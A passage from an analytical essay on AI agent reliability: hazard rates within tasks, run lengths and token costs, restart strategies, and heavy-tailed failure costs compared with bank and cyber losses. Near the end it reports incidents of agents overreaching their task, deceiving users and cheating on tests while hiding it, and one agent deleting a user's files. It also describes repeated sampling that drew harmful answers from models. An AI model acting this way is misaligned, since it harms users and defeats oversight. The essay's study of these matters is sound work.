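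GPT-5 falls between these extremes. METR reported that, of the tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always solved a third, never solved a third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had an even chance of success in each run on the remaining third, two runs would both succeed on 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/4), or 42%, of the tasks.

This pattern extends well beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of the combinations of agent and task in METR's data, the agent's runs either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and only human time affected the chance of success, the expected figure would be about 60%. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. The gap between 60% and 83% suggests that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and that an agent may also be unusually good or bad at a particular task.

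Repeated runs of one task therefore add less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. In the GPT-5 example, the correlation between two runs of the same task is 2/3, so six runs of one task measure average success at that task length about as precisely as single runs of 1.4 different tasks.

### Typical and average tasks

Hidden difficulty also explains why Moss's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much shorter for tasks drawn at random than for tasks of average difficulty. The two horizons are the same at 50%, because unusually easy tasks raise average success as much as unusually hard ones lower it.

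In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for agents as an average task 4.7 times as long. The 80th percentile of a normal distribution is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so this spread in difficulty could shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of at most about 4.7^0.84, or 3.7. Moss's two figures differ by a factor of 26, so the spread cannot explain the whole gap. The rest probably arises because the model also lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones. Even a strong agent often fails a task that separates them poorly.

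### Estimating the hazard from repeated runs

Agreement between runs also lets us estimate how the hazard changes within a task. With a constant hazard λ, an agent's chance of succeeding twice on a task of length t is e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also its chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long with the same hazard. If hidden difficulty has the same distribution at every length, then averaged over tasks, two successes at length t are also as likely as one success at length 2t.

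For a Weibull with shape k, the factor of 2 becomes 2^(1/k). Zhao estimates k by measuring how far the curve for two successes is shifted from the curve for one. With β = 0.8, the chance of two successes at the 50% horizon is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if the hazard is constant and 43% if k is 2. More agreement between runs implies a higher k. This is because more of the average curve's gradual decline then comes from differences between tasks, so the chance of success within each task must fall more steeply.

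GPT-5's 42% corresponds to a k of about 1.6. Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 from METR's newer data is 2.2, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 3.8. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the horizon at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all of four runs. The ordinary 50% horizon was, on average, about 2.4 times as long as this one. If hazards were constant, it would be four times as long.

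Zhao applied the method to METR's two public collections of runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. No interval in the main analyses was entirely below k = 1, so the runs gave no evidence of a falling hazard. For the leading models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely above 1.

| Data included | Leading models with a clearly rising hazard, older data | Leading models with a clearly rising hazard, newer data |
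|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from batches started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people had timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

The last two rows weaken the case for a rising hazard. In the newer data, the result appears only when timed and estimated tasks are combined. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also fall. Across all eligible models, the median k was about 1.5 in the main analysis, 1.3 on timed tasks and 1.0 on estimated ones. Zhao suggests that either the task mix or errors in the human times could be responsible, but could not tell which.

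The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If a faulty server made several runs fail together, these shared failures would look like hidden difficulty and raise the estimate of k. Zhao found no sign of such a correlation, but in simulations the test detected a modest correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. Only a much larger correlation, between 0.26 and 0.65 depending on the model, would bring the leading models' estimates in the newer data down to the value for a constant hazard.

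### Long tasks may be harder from the start

Even with independent runs, the method works only if the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of two-hour tasks. It may have an 80% chance of getting through the first hour of a two-hour task and then a 50% chance of getting through the second, so its hazard rises within the task. Or it may have a 63% chance of getting through each hour, so its hazard is constant but the longer task is harder from the start.

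The final results are the same in both cases. Zhao proves that this problem arises whenever success rates fall as tasks get longer. One can then fit a single survival curve to the results, as if every short task were the start of a longer one, and no statistical method that uses only final results can show that this interpretation is wrong.

Zhao reports that an anonymous 2026 conference submission, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, independently reanalysed METR's data and also found values of k above 1 after allowing for hidden difficulty. It acknowledges the same limitation. If hidden difficulty grows as a power of task length, the estimated k is the true k plus the exponent of that power. For example, if the hazard is constant within each task (k = 1) but 41% higher in tasks twice as long, the exponent is 0.5 and the estimate will be 1.5.

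To test whether the opening steps are equally hard in short and long tasks, Zhao built tasks in which the longer version begins with the same steps as the shorter one. The agent receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the current value by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Success on those steps was lower in the longer version for 65 problems, higher for 17 and equal for 18.

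Three more comparisons on new problems, some with different sampling settings, gave drops of 14, 13 and 10 percentage points. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, extending the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 steps by 32 points. Longer tasks were therefore harder from the start for both models, contrary to the assumption.

Longer lists caused most of the drop in Qwen3-8B's success. When Zhao doubled the lists' length but still asked for 24 values, the share of correct runs fell by 11.5 percentage points, although the prompt was only 144 tokens longer. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half the drop, and success also fell when Zhao asked for more steps without changing the lists.

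The hazard also rose within the runs. If the average hazard had not risen, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the chance of getting all 48 right averaged about 50 percentage points below this minimum. But estimates from final results exaggerated the rise, giving a k of about 7.4, compared with 3.8 from following the runs step by step. If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, estimates from its data will exaggerate k in the same way.

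These experiments used two fairly small models and one kind of arithmetic problem, with no tools and no code to debug. Stronger models can also do worse when a prompt contains more work. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected science questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly in all three attempts. When they put ten of these questions in one prompt, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points on an unselected set of questions in groups of six.

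Li and colleagues suggest that models reason less about each question when given more questions at once. Across the open-weight models they tested, the amount of reasoning per question was typically proportional to the number of questions raised to the power −0.54, so a question in a group of ten got about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Questions that needed long reasoning were affected most. This explanation fits Zhao's arithmetic chains poorly, because Qwen3-8B wrote more text per step on the longer version (195 tokens, compared with 144 on the shorter one).

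### Following errors step by step

Experiments that score each step can measure the hazard directly instead of inferring it from final results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so any failure was one of execution. Most models made almost no errors on the first step. But when models answered without first writing out their reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

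Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy over a long correct history, but their own past mistakes still lowered it. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected by past mistakes.

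If the first error makes the whole task fail, only a long history can raise the hazard, because a model that has not yet erred has no mistakes to copy. In most real projects, an agent can survive small errors, so its past mistakes can also raise the hazard. An agent that misreads a file early on may recover from that error but be more likely to make a serious one later.

Reasoning models could also carry out far longer sequences in one response. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, this corresponds to about one error per 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one per 1,900 for Claude. Sinha and colleagues caution that real agents have many possible actions and can sometimes correct mistakes, neither of which this test measures.

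One agent can have several hazards that change in different ways. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without reasoning first. For each record, the model had to update a counter, add two numbers and check whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, it never got the counter wrong. Its error rate on the sums and codes stayed at about 0.4% per step. The hazard for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterward.

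Much of this rise came from the task becoming harder. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier could occur only late in the ledger, and the model missed many of them. It missed codes that had last appeared only 5 or 40 records earlier no more often late in the run than early on. But false alarms on new codes also increased, from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740. The experiment could not show whether elapsed steps, the length of the text or the number of stored codes was responsible.

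Serval then inserted irrelevant text before each record. This made the counter fail in all 20 runs but had little measurable effect on the sums and codes. An agent's hazard may therefore depend on which part of the work a distraction affects, as well as how long the agent has been running.

Some failures are most common at the start. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward immediately or keep waiting for a larger one. About 18% gave in, a third of them at the first step. The hazard fell sharply afterwards, but these figures combine eight models under 64 sets of conditions. The combinations most likely to give in drop out early, so the fall could be another effect of mixing different groups.

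### Checkpoints and tasks of several lengths

To test whether long tasks are harder from the start, Zhao proposes building tasks in several lengths with the same opening and recording whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint fixed in advance. For example, a short software task might require an agent to move one table to a new database, and a longer version might require it to move that table first and then twenty others. The checkpoint would test whether the agent had moved the first table correctly. If agents passed it less often in the longer version, longer tasks would be harder from the start, and estimates of k from final results would be too high. Several checkpoints within one run would show directly whether failures become more frequent as the agent works.

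Running the same problem at both lengths isn't essential. Zhao randomly split the 100 problems from one experiment into halves 200 times, each time using only the short versions of the problems in one half and only the long versions of those in the other. The difference between short and long versions was statistically significant in every split. In another experiment with a smaller effect, it was significant in 76% of splits.

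Checkpoints are harder to design for agent tasks than for arithmetic. Agents can reach the same goal in different ways, so a checkpoint should test the state of the work rather than whether the agent took a particular action. An agent may also fail a checkpoint and later correct the error, so the evaluator would need to record recoveries as well as errors.

The results could also guide how people divide long projects. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its failure rate fell to about that of a 24-step task. Splitting a real project this way would help only if someone could check the intermediate result before the agent continued.

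## How long agents run and what they cost

An agent's time and tokens cost money whether or not it succeeds. In everyday use, most of an agent's jobs are small and a few are enormous. Published measurements do not show how heavy the tails are, partly because users and evaluators stop many of the longest runs. They do suggest that cost varies more between tasks than between runs of the same task, which limits what an agent can gain by starting again.

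### Running times, steps and tokens

Agent logs divide activity into calls, turns and sessions. A call is one request to the language model, a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops, and a session can contain many turns. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers 121 million calls in 13.9 million sessions of Microsoft 365 services, or about nine calls per session. A session's elapsed time is a poor measure of work because it can include long idle periods. In the 24-hour logs behind *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which include 35,037 coding-agent sessions, sessions spent far more time idle than running.

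Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to ordinary work, which would mean that the tail depends on the users as well as the agent.

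Anthropic did not fit a distribution to these durations, but the two percentiles rule out an exponential. With a median of 45 seconds, an exponential would have a 99.9th percentile of 7.5 minutes. A lognormal with σ = 1.3 matches both observed percentiles, and so does a log-logistic with a tail exponent of 1.7, which has infinite variance. One turn in a million would last more than about 7 hours under the lognormal and more than 45 hours under the log-logistic.

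Two other sources give step and token counts. *TraceLab* (2026) analyzes real sessions with Claude and with OpenAI's Codex. It describes session lengths as heavy-tailed, with a few very long sessions dominating, and gives percentiles for single steps. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two of Alibaba's open-weight models eight times each on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source software.

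| Source | Quantity | Median | Mean | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Duration of a Claude Code turn | 45 seconds | Not reported | 99.9th percentile: over 45 minutes |
| *TraceLab* | Output tokens per step, Claude | 252 | 690 | 99th percentile: 6,571 |
| *TraceLab* | Appended input tokens per step, Claude | 857 | 8,479 | 99th percentile: 232,206 |
| Shen and colleagues | Steps per run, Qwen3.6-27B | 58 | 61 | 8% of runs reached the 100-step limit |
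| Shen and colleagues | Steps per run, Qwen3.5-9B | 99 | 85 | 48% of runs reached the 100-step limit |

Output per step looks roughly lognormal. A lognormal distribution matched to the median and 99th percentile has σ = 1.4 and a mean of about 670 tokens, close to the actual 690. Appended input is much more uneven: its mean is above its 90th percentile of 5,342 tokens, and the published percentiles imply that the 10% of steps with the most appended input account for at least 71% of all appended tokens. This tail has an upper limit because a model can process only so much text at once.

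The step counts show no sign of a heavy tail, but with a limit of 100 steps they could not. Even if step counts had a fairly thin tail, token counts could have a heavy one, because the model usually rereads the whole history at every step. If each step adds a tokens, a run of n steps processes

a · (1 + 2 + … + n) = a · n(n + 1)/2

tokens, which is roughly proportional to n². Squaring a quantity doubles its log spread and halves its tail exponent. Step counts with a tail exponent of 3 would have a finite variance, but the token counts would have an exponent of 1.5 and an infinite variance.

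Cost grows more slowly than the token count, because providers charge less for text the model has already processed. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that cutting a task's description to a bare user story raised the number of steps by 16% and the cost by 30%. If cost grew as the square of the number of steps, it would have risen by 35%.

### The same task, run again

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though some runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30. Four draws from a lognormal distribution typically show that twofold gap when σ is about 0.34. Smékal measured the spread more directly by running Moonshot's Kimi K3 fifteen times on each combination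 of task, description and reasoning effort, and found a typical log spread in cost of 0.29.

Both figures are well below the 0.78 for different people's times on one of METR's tasks. The comparison is loose because it is between repeated runs of one model and attempts by different people on different tasks. Smékal also used only five tasks, and Kimi K3 solved four of them at least 98% of the time. The 30-fold differences are far too large for a lognormal with σ = 0.34, so some tasks must have a much wider spread, or some of the cheap runs ended early. Bai and colleagues found the largest variation between runs on the most expensive tasks.

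Differences between tasks are larger. In Bai and colleagues' data, the task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more per run than the task that used the fewest. They describe the right tail as heavy but do not fit a distribution to it. Experts' estimates of how long tasks would take a human predicted token use poorly. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from four others, the median error was 161%. One trial run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%.

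Long runs also fail more often. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs are longer and more variable than successful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the OpenHands agent's failed runs took 44 more steps on average than its successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for 19 agents, because hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, the successful agents took more steps, so an agent should not give up on a run just because it is long.

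### What a limit does to an average

When an evaluator stops runs at a limit L, the average running time is the area under the survival curve up to L. Raising the limit by one step adds P(X > L) to the average, because only the runs that are still going use the extra step. Each extra step beyond 100 would at first add about 0.08 steps to the average for Qwen3.6-27B and almost half a step for Qwen3.5-9B. The average of 85 steps for Qwen3.5-9B, the weaker model, therefore depends as much on the limit as on the model.

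Some runs that hit a limit would succeed if allowed to continue, but others would not. Smékal first used a limit of 60 steps, which mostly stopped runs with sparse descriptions and would have biased the comparison against them. When Smékal repeated the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120 steps, 108 completed successfully. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, did a similar test on four tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had failed in all five attempts with a limit of 30 calls. They made 20 new attempts with a limit of 60 calls, and none reached its first correct solution after call 30. Seventeen broke down after three invalid tool responses in a row.

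Some researchers leave out censored runs like these. *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of agents' failures, began with 7,936 runs and removed those that timed out, leaving 6,511. Removing them is a sensible way to collect complete records, but the remaining runs cannot show how long agents take.

Users also censor runs by interrupting them. In Claude Code, new users interrupt about 5% of turns and more experienced users about 9%. In a sample of interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Like the cancellations at SiP, these interruptions are probably related to how much longer the work would have taken. A turn also ends when Claude asks a question, even if most of the work remains.

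### Attempts until success

The total cost also depends on how many attempts an agent needs. If every attempt at a task succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of attempts needed, N, has a thin-tailed distribution with P(N > n) = (1 − p)ⁿ and a mean of 1/p.

Now suppose that p varies across tasks and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that a randomly chosen task needs more than n attempts is

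P(N > n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

The agent solves half the tasks on the first attempt and 90% within nine. But the number of attempts, N, has an infinite mean, because the mean is the sum of P(N > n) over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is the divergent series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Each task with success probability p has a finite mean of 1/p, but the few tasks with a tiny p need so many attempts that the average over tasks diverges. Repeated failure is also evidence that a task has a tiny p. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2), so it falls from 50% at the start to 10% after eight failures.

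Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Earlier studies gave models k attempts at each problem and found that −ln(average success rate) fell as a power of k, although on any single problem it should fall exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). The uniform distribution has b = 1. When few problems remain unsolved, −ln(success rate) is almost equal to the unsolved share, so b is also the tail exponent of N. The mean number of attempts is infinite when b is 1 or less.

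They tested this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In both cases the success rate on each problem rose exponentially towards 100%, while the average followed a power law. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B. It eventually gave a harmful answer to every prompt, and its average did not follow a power law, which is what the theory predicts for a model with no very small values of p.

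Those experiments used single answers, but Shen and colleagues' runs allow a rough calculation for agents. Qwen3.6-27B solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. If p, the chance of solving a task in one run, were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 17 tasks would fall in each group. A beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, roughly fits the counts with b ≈ 0.27. At that exponent, ten times as many attempts would solve fewer than half of the remaining tasks. But eight runs cannot distinguish a 1% chance of success from zero, so some of the 28 tasks may be impossible for this agent.

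### When restarting helps

In the late 1990s Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues found heavy-tailed running times in programs that solve problems such as scheduling by guided trial and error. Such a program makes a guess, works out the consequences and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. After a bad early guess, it can spend a very long time searching through options that contain no solution, while another run with different random choices solves the same problem almost at once. Restarting with new random choices can therefore save a lot of time.

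Let T be the time that one run needs to succeed, and suppose the program restarts whenever a run reaches a cutoff c. Each attempt takes E[min(T, c)] on average, where E denotes the mean, and the program needs 1/P(T ≤ c) attempts on average. The expected total time is therefore

E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

If T is exponential, restarting at any cutoff c leaves the expected time unchanged. If T follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of one hour and α = 1.5, the expected time is 3 hours without restarts and 2.3 hours with restarts at a cutoff of 3.5 hours. With α = 1, a cutoff of 3 hours reduces the expected time from infinity to 3.1 hours.

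The case for restarting assumes that running times vary by chance between runs of the same task. Suppose half of all runs take 1 hour and half take 100. If every run has an even chance of being short, restarting after an hour cuts the expected time from 50.5 hours to 2. But if half the tasks always take 1 hour and the other half always take 100, restarting after an hour means the long tasks never finish. A histogram of running times pooled across tasks would look the same in both cases, so a heavy tail in pooled data doesn't show that restarting would help.

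The best cutoff depends on a distribution that may be unknown in advance. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proposed a schedule that does not require knowing it. The successive cutoffs are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in a basic unit of time. The expected total time is at most a logarithmic factor worse than with the best fixed cutoff. Jain and Vedam point out that the schedule does not guarantee a higher chance of success within a fixed budget, because it may use up the budget on attempts that are too short.

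### Restarts for agents

Shen and colleagues' counts also show how much an agent could gain from restarts. Suppose a perfect monitor stopped every run that was going to fail and gave the agent one fresh run with a full budget. On a task with success probability p, the first run fails with probability 1 − p and the fresh one succeeds with probability p, so the success rate rises by p(1 − p). For Qwen3.6-27B, the counts imply an average gain of only 5 to 6 percentage points, because it solves most tasks either every time or never. The gain would be 22 points if it had its average success rate of 68% on every task.

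Real monitors also stop some runs that would have succeeded. Jain and Vedam give an example in which half of all runs would succeed and a monitor classifies 90% of runs correctly. Restarting flagged runs raises the success rate by 35 percentage points if fresh runs succeed 80% of the time, but lowers it by 5 points if they never succeed.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to detect failing runs on SWE-bench Verified. Stopping runs early saved 15% to 20% of tokens when they aimed to lose no more than 5% of the successful runs. Restarting from scratch after an alarm raised the success rates of three models by only 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. With a monitor that raised more false alarms, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6% to 66.8% when it restarted from scratch, and to 71.8% when the new run could look at the old run's code changes.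 Restarting with access to those changes used 44% more tokens than running each task once.

The success of a restart seems to depend on what the new run inherits. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which errors left in an agent's context make later errors more likely, and proves that clean restarts do better under those assumptions. Jain and Vedam cleared the conversation but kept all the agent's edits. The agent succeeded in none of 20 runs, compared with one of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 57%. Wang and colleagues' agent could inspect the old edits and discard them, which may explain its better results.

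Fixed cutoffs did not transfer between models. On seven tasks with a total budget of 30 calls, Jain and Vedam estimated that restarting GPT-5.6 Luna after 16 calls would raise its success rate by 2.3 points. The gain came from one failed run on one task, and it disappeared over 19 tasks. The same cutoff would have lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by 42 points, because it often needed more than 16 calls. Luby's schedule did worse than a single uninterrupted run for both models. DeepSeek's success rate under that schedule was zero, because none of the scheduled attempts was long enough.

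The best evidence for restarts comes from Shen and colleagues, who studied failed runs on tasks that Qwen3.6-27B solved in two to six of its eight attempts. They resumed each run many times from various intermediate steps to measure how its chance of success changed. The largest drop typically came about 28% of the way through, often when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, much like a search program making a bad early guess. In 30 of these runs, they found a point where a fresh start seemed at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. When they restarted the agent at that point with the remaining budget, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

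These were favorable cases, because only 21 of the 150 tasks had between two and six successes. Measuring the chance of success took about 331 extra runs for each failed run. Shen and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, asking leading AI models to mark the agent's first mistake. They estimated that restarting at the marked step would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

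## The cost of failures

A failed run costs at least its computing bill, and it can cost far more if the agent deletes data, pays the wrong supplier or exposes customers' records. The expected loss per task is the chance of failure multiplied by the average cost of a failure. A success rate gives the chance of failure but not the average cost.

Suppose the costs of an agent's failures follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100 and α = 1.2. The median failure costs $100 · 2^(1/1.2), or about $178, and the mean is $100 · 1.2/0.2, or $600. One failure in 100 costs more than about $4,640, and these failures average about $27,850. They account for 0.01^(1 − 1/1.2), or about 46%, of the expected loss.

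If this agent fails on 5% of its tasks, it loses an average of $30 per task. Another agent that fails on 10% of its tasks, but always at a cost of $200, loses an average of $20 per task. A buyer who compared only success rates would choose the first agent, even though its failures cost $10 more per task on average.

Testing would probably not correct the mistake. At a 5% failure rate, observing 50 failures takes about 1,000 tasks, and the chance that none of the 50 is among the worst 1% of failures is 0.99^50, or about 0.6. In samples with none of these worst failures, the average failure costs about $325, little more than half the true mean. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 300 failures, or 6,000 tasks. If an agent fails on 1% of its tasks, the same number of failures takes 30,000 tasks, so the average cost of a failure becomes harder to measure as agents become more reliable.

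### Operational losses at banks

Banks have kept records of comparable losses for decades. Regulators call a loss operational if it results from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. In one of the largest such losses, Société Générale lost $6 billion through fraudulent trading.

*The Modelling of Operational Risk*, a 2004 paper by Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy, analyzed more than 47,000 operational losses from 89 banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had collected the data in 2002. Moscadelli fitted a tail to the losses in each of eight business lines. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, the tail exponents ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1, two of them significantly. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, and if the fitted mean is infinite for one business line, it is infinite for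 the whole bank.

*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examines how infinite-mean losses affect risk management, including the benefit of diversification. Suppose a bank has two independent business lines whose losses have the same Pareto tail with exponent α, and each line has a 0.1% chance of losing more than v. A very large combined loss is about twice as likely as an equally large loss in a given line, so the combined loss that the bank exceeds with a 0.1% chance is about 2^(1/α) · v. With α = 1.2 this is 1.8v, less than the 2v that the bank would set aside for the two lines separately. With α = 0.7 it is 2.7v, so the bank would have to set aside more because of diversification.

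An obvious objection is that no bank can lose more than it is worth. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, agree, but point out that the limit may be too remote to show up in the data. At a bank worth $10 billion, most operational losses are below $10,000, and the records may never include a loss of $1 billion. Their solution is to transform the losses before fitting a tail. If the smallest loss is close to zero and the bank is worth H, each loss y becomes

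−H · ln(1 − y/H).

At the $10 billion bank, the transformation turns a loss of $100 million into $100.5 million and a loss of $9 billion into $23 billion. The transformed losses have no upper limit, so an analyst can fit an ordinary heavy-tailed distribution to them and then convert back to get a finite mean.

The resulting mean depends on H, and H limits only what the bank itself can lose. Cirillo and Taleb leave out losses that spread to others. For AI agents, those losses could be the larger share, because an agent working for a small company could cost customers more than the company is worth.

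*Infinite-mean models in risk management* defends unbounded models on the grounds that they often fit better and that imposing a bound can give unstable or misleading results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) also uses them, but concedes that nobody can be certain a real data set comes from one. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007) studied another heavy-tailed model, the g-and-h distribution. It stretches a normal variable and has a tail exponent of 1/h, so its mean is finite if h is below 1.

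Pooling data from 89 banks may also have made the tail heavier than it is at a typical bank. *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, by De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, instead begins with separate plots for each bank.

### Cyber losses

Cyber losses may be closer to the damage that agents can do, since both often involve software, data and access rights. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the number of personal records lost per data breach follows a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was the same for different types and sizes of organization. Because the exponent is below 1, total losses grow faster than the number of breaches, so twice as many breaches expose about 2^(1/0.7), or 2.7, times as many records.

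Record counts don't measure financial losses, but studies of financial losses give similar exponents. The table combines Maillart and Sornette's result with estimates that *Infinite-mean models in risk management* collects from other studies.

| Losses | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses in money | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Personal records lost per breach | 0.7 |
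| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 |
| Marine losses at a French insurer | 0.9 |

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) gives the distribution of cyber losses between 2008 and 2020. About 85% of events cost less than $2 million, 5% cost more than $10 million, 1.4% more than $100 million and 0.17% more than $1 billion. A power law with α = 0.72 and a lognormal with a log spread of 3.3 both roughly match these shares above $2 million. The lognormal has a finite mean of about $14 million. The chance of a loss above $100 billion would be about one in 16,000 under the power law and one in 136,000 under the lognormal.

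The tail also varies between types of event. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimated tail exponents separately for each type of cyber risk. The estimates varied widely, and some were consistent with an infinite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie and proposed classifying attacks by the heaviness of their tails.

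Selective reporting, which affects public records of AI failures too, can make a tail look heavier than it is. If the true exponent is 1.2 and a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to become public, the exponent among public losses is 1.2 − log₁₀ 2, or about 0.9. The public losses then appear to have an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite.

### What the records of agents' failures contain

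No public collection of AI agент failures appears to include enough monetary losses to estimate the tail of their distribution. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, describes 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so the catalogue partly reflects which companies publish details.

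METR rates each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The ratings therefore measure how hard an incident was to control, not how much damage it did. An agent that cheats on a test and hides it can receive a high rating without costing anyone money. METR also chose the most interesting of its own cases from more than 100 examples of cheating, and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

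The *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), maintained by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, separates incidents that harmed someone from demonstrations by researchers. It also records how autonomous the agent was and whether a safeguard worked. It does not count the agents that ran without incident, so it cannot show how often agents cause harm. Enkrypt AI warns that the incident counts depend on who publishes.

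Larger databases cover AI in general. Globaia reports over 14,000 entries in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and over 5,000 in the AI Incident Database. The second figure is probably a count of news reports rather than incidents, because the database's number for an incident from July 2026 is only 1671. In that incident, listed on the database's *AI agent system users* page, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory during a cleanup task. Putting a price on such a loss would require knowing what the files were worth and how many the owner could recover.

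Insurers have a stronger reason to estimate costs. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared an index of incidents involving leading AI systems with an index of their use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year and use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. They caution that the data are noisy and combine many kinds of event.

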